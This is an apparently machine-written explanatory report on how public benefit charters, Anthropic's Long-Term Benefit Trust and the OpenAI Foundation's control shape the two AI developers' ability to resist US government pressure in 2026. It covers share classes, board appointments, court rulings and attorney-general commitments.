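# Can public benefit charters and mission trusts help AI developers resist government pressure?

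## What are mission-controlled companies, and what forms does state pressure take?

Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers of artificial intelligence (AI), are for-profit companies whose investors have less say than usual in choosing the board. A trust with a public mission elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. Both companies adopted these arrangements mainly to stop investors from overriding the mission. Governments can also put pressure on a company, as one did on Anthropic in early 2026.

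The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration was then threatening to cancel Anthropic's contract and take other drastic steps by the next day.

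For a refusal like that to hold, someone in the company must have the authority to refuse and must keep their job afterwards. The question is whether a public mission, backed by a company's charter and by the way it chooses directors, makes this more likely. The same charter and selection process might also give a government a way to influence the company.

### Who decides in a company

Shareholders (US law often calls them stockholders) elect the directors and can remove them. The directors form a board, which oversees the company and picks the chief executive. The chief executive and the other officers hire staff, sign contracts and run the business day to day.

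When a company refuses a government's demand, an officer usually delivers the refusal, as Amodei did. But the board can dismiss that officer, and whoever elects the board can replace the directors, so the refusal lasts only as long as both accept it. Anthropic similarly argues, in its account of its trust, that the main mechanisms of accountability all push a board towards shareholders' financial interests, because only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and directors are often paid in shares.

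Even while they keep their seats, directors are bound by a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the body or purpose they serve. Care means, roughly, informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means not putting their private interests first. Trustees owe a similar duty.

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where this duty points directors of conventional corporations towards shareholders' returns. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors may consider employees, customers or the public only insofar as doing so advances shareholders' financial interests. A director who wants to turn down a lucrative defence contract therefore has to argue that refusing will benefit shareholders financially in the long run, perhaps by protecting the company's reputation or keeping engineers from leaving. Directors can often make such an argument,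 but it gets weaker as the government threatens to take away more revenue.

### Public benefit corporations, purpose trusts and nonprofit control

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long term.

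No Delaware court had ruled on how this balancing affects directors' duties until 29 July 2026, when a decision settled part of the question. The case concerned a private PBC that needed money. Its board formed an independent committee to negotiate with two existing investors, and the resulting deal let them increase their stake from about 25% of the company's stock to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing mainly that the committee had not properly checked the market for a better deal.

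In a conventional company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this cannot be the whole purpose of a public benefit corporation (PBC) director's duty, and he dismissed shareholders' claims about a financing. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) conclude that a PBC board should have "significant protection and flexibility" if it is informed and disinterested and has a rational purpose. They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which helped design Anthropic's trust, so they have an interest in reading the ruling generously. The ruling does support their conclusion, but the court was not asked whether a board may give up revenue to defy a government.

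The PBC form changes what directors may consider, but shareholders still elect them unless the charter provides otherwise. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance competing interests. A board could lawfully conclude that humanity benefits when a developer keeps its models out of autonomous weapons, or that it benefits when a democracy has the best weapons. Anthropic did not think the form alone was enough even to resist pressure from investors, because it lets directors consider the public without making them accountable to anyone who represents it.

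Purpose trusts and nonprofit control address the other half of the problem, the choice of directors. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries, and its trustees hold the property to achieve a stated purpose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a purpose trust under Delaware law. It holds a special class of shares that carry no economic rights but let it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

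The trust has no beneficiaries to enforce its purpose, so someone else must be able to. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company on the design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust agreement gives the right of enforcement to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. Neither the company nor these stockholders represent the public.

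Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit organisation has the power to choose the company's directors. A nonprofit has no owners who share in its earnings. Its board runs it to serve its mission, and if it is a charity, a state attorney general (a US state's chief law officer) supervises it. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation) has appointed, and can replace, every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC.

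In this report, "mission control" means the power of a body with a public mission to choose a company's directors. The Trust has this power at Anthropic, as does the Foundation at OpenAI, and both companies are also PBCs.

This power can be greater than the size of a shareholding suggests. In *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, Ebrahim reports that the Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group and appoints its entire board. He infers from the 26% stake that the Foundation's board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but the stake measures the Foundation's claim on the company's value. A government that wanted to remove a stubborn director would care about who appoints the board.

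Anthropic is the clearer case, since the Trust has no economic stake. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through another class of shares without economic rights. In its initial public offering, which closed on 20 November, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion ordinary shares to outside investors at $83 each, and none of those shares carries a vote on the directors the Trust elects (Anthropic, 2026).

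### From persuasion to seizure

State pressure here means any use of a government's power to make a company do what it would otherwise refuse. In rough order of force, it can take these forms:

1. Persuasion. Officials argue their case and attach no penalty. Fortune (2026) reported in March, for example, the Pentagon's argument that it should be able to use Claude in any way it deems lawful.
2. Contract demand. A government sets a condition as a customer, and the company may lawfully decline it. The Pentagon's insistence on "all lawful purposes" as a term of business was a contract demand.
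3. Exclusion from government business. On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War barred Anthropic's products from the supply chain for his department's contracts, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). He did so through a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security.
4. Investigation or tax threat. US charities report each year to the Internal Revenue Service to show that they still qualify for tax exemption, so an administration could threaten a nonprofit parent with a review of its status.
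5. Binding order. The government issues a command backed by law, which the company must obey unless a court suspends or annuls it. Kanchwala (2026), in *'We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their Request'*, reported a threat of one: officials spoke of invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.
6. Influence over appointments or ownership. A government might, for instance, make a licence conditional on receiving shares, or on a say in who fills the next vacancy among the trustees.
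7. Seizure. The state takes over the business or its assets, as President Truman did with American steel mills in 1952 before the Supreme Court ruled against him.

These forms are ranked by how much choice they leave the company, not by how much they harm it. A developer with many customers among defence contractors might well prefer a narrow binding order to a designation that drives those customers away. Governments also combine the forms. In February, Anthropic faced a contract demand, the threat of losing its contract, and a reported threat of a binding order.

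Any customer can stop buying from a company, but a government can also make its other suppliers stop. Rita Lin, the federal judge in California who heard one of Anthropic's two challenges, relied on this difference in March. According to Fortune, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, and that its measures looked like punishment. She ruled for Anthropic again in August.

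On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under a separate statute. The court read that statute as requiring only a reasonable security concern, even if the supplier meant no harm. According to Steptoe, the evidence that persuaded the court included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. On this reasoning, a company may lawfully decline a contract demand, but the government may then use the company's objections as grounds for excluding it.

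### Concession and capture

Political capture is lasting control of a company's decisions by a government or faction for its own ends. The definition includes factions because an administration, a party or a security agency may want things from an AI developer that the rest of the state does not.

A single concession gives the government less than control over who runs the company. If Anthropic had dropped its limit on autonomous weapons in February to save the contract, the same directors and officers would have kept their posts and could have tried to restore the limit at the next renewal. If the government had instead obtained the right to fill vacancies among the trustees, Anthropic might not have changed any policy that day. But within a few years the government would have been able to choose most of the board, and after that it would not have needed to make demands.

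The line between pressuring a company and capturing it is blurry in practice. A company that always gives way because the consequences of refusing are too severe ends up in roughly the same position as a captured one, even if its board hasn't changed. Signs of capture include the government no longer having to ask, and nobody who might refuse still being in a position to do so.

Personal ties to an administration are weak evidence, by themselves, that it has captured a company. Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, sits on the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, but Anthropic was still fighting the Trump administration in court when Reuters reported this, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Regulation is also different from capture, because a law that applies to every developer and that courts can review may force a company to act on one matter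 but leave its board in charge of the rest.

### Four tests

How much a mission structure helps a company resist government pressure depends on who in the company can refuse, who can remove those people, what they may lawfully refuse, and what consequences follow if they do.

The body that guards the mission may not be the one with the power to refuse a particular demand. Anthropic's Trust elects directors, but Anthropic expects the board to make the important decisions, so the trustees can support a refusal or penalize giving in, but they don't sign or decline contracts themselves. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can halt a release. That power would help if a government wanted an unsafe model released early, but much less if it wanted different terms for a model already on sale.

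Anthropic's officers depend on the board to keep their positions, and most of its directors depend on the Trust, so it matters who chooses the trustees. Under the 2023 design, Morley and colleagues write, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company. This keeps the choice away from both shareholders and government officials, but it also gives outsiders a reason to try to influence a very small group of people.

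A company's legal right to refuse state pressure depends far more on the form of the pressure than on the company's mission. A charter can specify what directors should weigh when a customer proposes terms, but it cannot release the company from a valid order under a statute. A director who believes that such an order betrays the mission still has to obey it, challenge it in court or resign.

When a company refuses a government demand, customers who had no part in the decision can also be harmed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors and subcontractors who rely on Anthropic's models now face legal risk and disruption, because the government "only had to win once" in the two cases. This gives them a reason to leave regardless of what they think of the company's limits.

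Seventeen former senior national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit in October to reconsider its ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes them as arguing that the ruling would let this and future administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration urged the judges on 18 November to deny the request.

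## Who controls Anthropic, and who can overrule its trust?

Anthropic's trustees choose most of its directors. Its seven co-founders control nearly every other shareholder vote, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company as chief executive and president. People who buy shares on the stock exchange cannot outvote either group. This division of power took its present form in 2026 and differs in important ways from the one Anthropic announced in 2023.

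### The Trust as Anthropic set it up in 2023

Anthropic provided for a mission body, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", in its first investment documents in 2021, but did not plan for it to elect a director before 2023. It spent the intervening time revising the plan with outside lawyers. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it then amended its charter, at the close of its Series C funding round, to create the Class T stock that only the Trust holds.

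The Trust has the same purpose as the company, which includes looking after stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic expected the trustees to concern themselves mainly with extreme events. It gave the example of leaders tempted to be first to market when they should be checking future models for catastrophic risks or giving them "nation-state level security". That example includes foreign governments as potential thieves of the models, but not a government that makes demands as a customer or a lawmaker.

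The Trust has five voting trustees, whom Anthropic describes as financially disinterested. A Delaware trust institution serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow duties meant to keep the Trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board picked the initial five voting trustees after a year-long search: Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, which Morley and colleagues compare to how hospital directors choose theirs. Because their terms last one year, the trustees could also drop a colleague at the next annual vote without proving misconduct.

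Trustees can request any information that is reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, and the charter entitles them to advance notice of certain actions that could materially affect the company. Anthropic may withhold some information, for instance to protect customer confidentiality. Since some customers are governments, this exception could conceivably keep trustees from seeing the terms of a defence contract, although Morley and colleagues do not discuss such a case.

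The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and eventually three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised enough money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. The charter also gave investors from Series C onwards one seat.

Stockholders kept a way to override the trustees. Morley and colleagues describe three routes for making a material change to the Trust or its rights:

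- The trustees and the stockholders both consent.
- The trustees and the company's directors both consent. This route closes once the trustees have the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders agrees, with or without the trustees.

Anthropic called the supermajority vote a "failsafe" and said it was needed because the Trust was new and someone had to be able to fix it if the experiment went wrong. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained power, because Anthropic expected that by then it would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages in these 2023 accounts.

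### Five classes of stock

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 10 November. The prospectus describes five classes of common stock, which the table summarises as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
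|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share; together 49.9% on general shareholder matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors; generally no other vote | No |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
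| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a narrow set of matters | No |

Founder LLC decides how to vote the Class F share. Each continuing founder has one vote in the LLC and the majority decides, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The LLC's members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is described in the prospectus as "often referred to as a co-founder", is not a member.

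Founders of other technology companies often hold shares with extra votes, and their control weakens as they sell. The 50.1% does not shrink this way. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report, the prospectus says that the special voting rights do not depend on the holders' economic stake and will not be diluted. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that the structure has no direct precedent among public companies, and that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

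Class N shares give Anthropic's biggest commercial partners no vote in its elections. Google and Amazon hold these shares, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the prospectus in his newsletter, thezvi. Both companies sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares and the buyer gets a vote, but the sale only changes who holds the 49.9%.

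According to Mowshowitz, employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. These shares are normally the smallest part of the structure, but they matter in determining who can overrule the Trust.

### Who fills the seats

Anthropic's board had seven members in the spring of 2026. The trustees alone elect and remove a majority of the directors, which on a board of that size is four. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, but the founders' Class F share decides the result. Four of the seven founders can direct that share, so they could elect a candidate even if the other three founders, every employee and every outside investor were opposed. The seat that the 2023 charter set aside for investors therefore has no real counterpart on this board.

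The founders cannot use Class F to remove a director whom the Trust has elected. According to NDTV Profit, the Class F vote covers elections for directors other than the Class T directors.

Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, traced in mid-2026 how the Trust had used its seats. On 14 April Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and that Trust appointees now made up a majority of the board. The deadline that Anthropic had set itself was September 2027. But on 22 May another Trust appointee, Jay Kreps, stepped down. That left six directors:

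- Dario Amodei, chief executive
- Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board
- Yasmin Razavi, whom stockholders elected
- Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and lead independent director, whom the Trust elected
- Chris Liddell, who joined on 13 February 2026
- Vas Narasimhan, who joined on 14 April 2026 as a Trust appointee

Kingston counted three of the six directors as the Trust's and had seen no timetable for replacing Kreps. The vacancy matters because a board normally needs a majority to act. Three directors can block a proposal, but they cannot dismiss a chief executive whom the other three support. The Trust has the right to a majority even while a seat is vacant, but it can win a contested vote only if it has filled every seat.

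It is also unclear who the fourth Trust appointee was in April. Anthropic's announcements about Kreps and Hastings mentioned the Trust, but its announcement of Liddell's appointment did not. Kingston at first took Liddell to be the fourth, then thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei. Mowshowitz calls one of the Class T seats "trickier" than the others. If a founder occupies one of the four seats, the Trust has at most three directors from outside the founding group, one short of a majority of seven. The trustees could presumably replace Daniela Amodei, but a trust that relies on the company's president for its majority is a weak check on the company's management.

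Under Nasdaq's rules, the Trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is allowed to skip some requirements about independent directors. Anthropic uses this exemption for its nominating and corporate governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, according to KSL. Anthropic says that all members of its audit and compensation committees are independent directors.

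Shah, who chairs the Trust, is the only one of the five founding trustees still serving. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, he joined Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Anthropic planned to add a fifth trustee later. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of them can choose four of the company's seven directors.

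### What the trustees cannot do

The trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit notes that the prospectus lets them act only by electing and removing Class T directors. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that management continues to run the company from day to day. In 2023 Anthropic said it did not expect the Trust to intervene in its ordinary commercial strategy.

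Suppose Anthropic's management accepted a government's terms and the trustees thought this betrayed the mission. The trustees could urge the directors to reverse the decision and, if the Class T directors refused, remove them and elect others. The new majority could then instruct the chief executive to withdraw from the contract, or replace him. Each step takes time, and the trustees would need to find four suitable people willing to join the board during a dispute with a government. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline only days away. With so little time, the Trust's influence comes mostly from the directors it has already elected.

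In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that investors and clients asked Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. His answer is less reassuring to investors now, because once the Trust has filled all four of its board seats, the directors it elected can dismiss a chief executive by four votes to three.

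### Who can change or abolish the Trust

The founders could respond to such a dismissal by trying to change the Trust. Whether they would succeed is the most important open question about who controls Anthropic.

Before the prospectus appeared, commentators generally saw the override as a power that investors could use against the Trust. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. If Class F votes count towards the supermajority, however, all the other shareholders together have 49.9% of the vote and cannot reach any majority unless Founder LLC votes with them. The founders could then veto outside attempts to abolish the Trust.

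The founders might also have most of the votes they need to abolish the Trust themselves. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Checking this requires knowing how large a majority the charter demands and which classes of stock count towards it. The detailed summaries of the prospectus by Financial Express and NDTV Profit include neither, so for now the claim rests on Mowshowitz's reading.

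By a rough calculation, the seven founders control nearly 57% of Anthropic's general vote. They hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, according to figures that Financial Express took from the amended prospectus. Those figures include some stock options and other rights that are not yet shares, as well as shares that Dario Amodei votes as a proxy. Observer reports that a price of $78 a share would have valued Anthropic at about $1.02 trillion, which implies roughly 13.1 billion shares. The founders' Class A shares are thus about 13% of the total, which gives them around 6.5 points of the 49.9% of the vote that belongs to Class A. The rest of their vote comes from the Class F share. The founders' true share of the vote could be somewhat higher, because Class N shares are part of the total but do not vote.

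Suppose, for illustration, that changing the Trust took two-thirds of the general vote. The founders would be about 10 points short and would need a little under a quarter of the other Class A votes. Employees might supply those by themselves if they held enough stock. With a threshold of 85%, the founders would need about two-thirds of the other Class A votes, so they would have to persuade many outside investors.

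The result would be different if Class E shares count. They carry votes only on limited matters, but a change to the Trust may well be one of them. The founders might then need agreement only from their employees. That would be a different check from the one Anthropic's lawyers described in 2023, when they presented the supermajority vote as a way to protect stockholders' interests.

An earlier version of Anthropic's charter contained another obstacle to changing the Trust. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, amending the charter to modify the Trust required both a stockholder vote that reached a "Transfer Approval Threshold" and the approval of at least 75% of the board, or six directors on a board of seven. Four of the seven hold the Trust's seats, so at least three of those four would have to agree, and the trustees could remove any who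 looked likely to do so. If this rule survives in the current charter, the founders and employees could not change the Trust's rights in the charter if the trustees were determined to stop them.

The charter gives the Class T stock its power to elect directors, but a separate document, the Trust Agreement, governs the trustees who hold that stock. Someone who could rewrite the agreement might put different people in charge of the stock without changing the stock itself. The LessWrong post argues that the board's 75% requirement strongly protects the charter from changes, but not necessarily the agreement.

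The Trust is much easier to change if the trustees cooperate. Under the 2023 rules, the trustees and the stockholders can amend it together. If this requires only an ordinary majority of stockholders, four founders can provide it, and they and the trustees could redesign the Trust without any outside investor's support.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T stock. KSL reports that even if someone not bound by the mission obtained it, the company's rules would still require directors to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". But as at any public benefit corporation, this legal duty leaves directors wide discretion, and the new holder of the stock would choose most of them.

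### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' share is not permanent. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition period begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The whole process takes 540 days, about a year and a half, from the day the number drops below three.

Control could become very concentrated before then. Each continuing founder has one vote, so the number needed to direct the Class F share falls as founders leave, from four of seven to three of five to two of three. If only three founders remained, two of them could decide how to cast 50.1% of the vote.

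Once Class F is gone, ordinary shareholders elect the directors whom the Trust does not. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Companies used to adopt this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because an outsider cannot replace the whole board at one meeting. On a board of seven, even an investor who won every election open to shareholders would hold three seats to the Trust's four.

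The founders' departure should therefore strengthen the Trust. The Class E votes disappear along with Class F, so the alliance of founders and employees that Mowshowitz describes would lose its special votes. Public shareholders might still assemble a supermajority to override the trustees, but this is difficult in a company with many small shareholders, a lot of whom never vote. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point, but he thinks this is a long way off, well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world.

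### Is the Trust powerless?

Critics had suggested well before the prospectus appeared that the Trust might be powerless. They objected mainly to Anthropic's secrecy. The company cited the Trust as evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit, but it had not published the Trust Agreement or said how many stockholders it would take to override the trustees, so it had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders opposed. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* described the charter as somewhat reassuring, but concluded that the answers to crucial questions were still in the agreement and that much depended on who owned which stock.

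Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, but the Trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until April 2026, and they lost that majority within six weeks when Kreps resigned. Kingston noticed that Anthropic's own description of the Trust still described the majority as a future event after the company had announced it.

Defenders replied that a power can matter even if someone else can override it. Congress can overturn a US president's veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but the veto still gives the president power. Critics answered that the veto has no practical effect when two-thirds of each chamber is united against the president. Both are right, so the Trust's power depends on how easily the people with enough votes to override it could act together.

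The prospectus has made it hard to defend the claim that the Trust is powerless against outside investors. In 2024 the fear was that investors, including Amazon and Google, would combine to remove a trust that was costing them money. Those two companies now hold stock without a general vote, and the founders' share outweighs that of all the other investors. Anthropic also confirmed in the prospectus, for which it is legally liable to investors, that the Trust elects and removes a majority of the board.

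The Trust's power against the founders is much less certain. They set it up, say they share its mission, and would presumably be reluctant to abolish it for profit. But a disagreement over a government's demands might not be about profit. The founders could sincerely believe that serving a government was best for humanity while the trustees believed the opposite. If Mowshowitz is right about the votes, the founders could then overrule the trustees with their employees' help. They could do the same if the trustees wanted to give in and the founders didn't.

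Other criticism concerns the trustees' expertise. Kingston worried that the Trust had lost its AI safety experts, and that its members now covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the risk of losing control of AI systems. Christiano, the founding trustee with the most obvious background in that problem, is no longer on the Trust. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This lack of safety expertise is a serious weakness if the trustees have to judge whether a model is safe to release. It matters less when a government makes demands, because trustees then need to understand how governments work and what a company can safely refuse them.

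## Who controls OpenAI, and what can its foundation stop?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT, and one of the Foundation's committees can halt the release of a model. Formally, this is more power than Anthropic's Trust has over Anthropic. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves.

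### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to help expand its research, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

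The nonprofit's board directly controlled how the subsidiary was managed, and the mission came before profit, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's plans to restructure. A former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups wrote the statement.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board used its power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details. Investors had no vote. Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters article from three days later, which reported that some investors were considering suing the board.

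Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder overruled them. But if they had insisted on dismissing him, they would have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff.

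A nonprofit board that tried to stop its chief executive from accepting a government's terms could end up in a similar position, since management and investors might both want the deal. A board's job is easier when the chief executive refuses the terms, as Amodei did in February 2026. The board then only has to support him, and employees who agree with his reasons have no reason to leave.

### The 2025 restructuring

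In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. But the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so it answers to the attorneys general of both states. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

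The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, both pressed OpenAI to change the plan. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions on safety, the use of charitable assets and keeping OpenAI in California.

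OpenAI's new structure protects its mission less than the old one did, although its chair, Bret Taylor (2025), claimed in *Built to benefit everyone* that it "maintains the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the profit caps are gone and all shareholders now hold ordinary equity. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company developed, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI. According to Not For Private Gain, neither protection survived. The Foundation no longer manages the business, but it chooses the company's directors and has a right to approve decisions about safety and security.

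Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether the conversion was proper.

### Who owns the company and who picks its board

The Foundation's Class N common stock gives it the power to choose OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds the stock. Anthropic's Class N shares, by contrast, belong to business partners and normally carry no vote.

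When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the Foundation's stake would have fallen to 22.3% if OpenAI issued new shares for all of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026.

The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reports that the Foundation valued its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public might be better off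 with caution.

Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but other stockholders can help remove them. The company's certificate of incorporation allows a two-thirds vote of stockholders to remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Microsoft could then block the removal by also voting against it. If the Foundation's stake is now 22.3%, the required share of the remaining votes is about 86%. Even if the removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

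The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. OpenAI says it has the same directors on both "to avoid fragmented governance". The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was a founding trustee of Anthropic's Trust. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, removing a company director takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano would need at least four more, all from people who also sit on the company's board.

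Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's control becomes "effectively meaningless" if these shared directors are loyal mainly to the company. The special stock would then mostly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. That protection could help them whether they wanted to refuse a government or give in to it.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The California memorandum and the Delaware statement contain largely the same commitments. The memorandum, which the California Attorney General's office (2025) published in full, also sends any dispute to a San Francisco court and bars either side from ending the agreement alone.

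The most important commitment is that, on safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is much stricter than PBC directors' usual duty to balance different interests. If refusing a government's demand counted as a safety or security issue, the directors could not give in merely to save a lucrative contract. They could still argue that a company without customers cannot carry out its mission, so the rule might change their reasons more than their decision.

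The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings and receives the information that directors regularly get.

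Other clauses are meant to stop OpenAI from dismantling this structure quietly. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell major assets or create stock that can vote for directors (except some Class B shares). Before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice. The memorandum does not give him a veto, but the notice gives him time to go to court. Delaware's attorney general also receives advance notice of significant changes.

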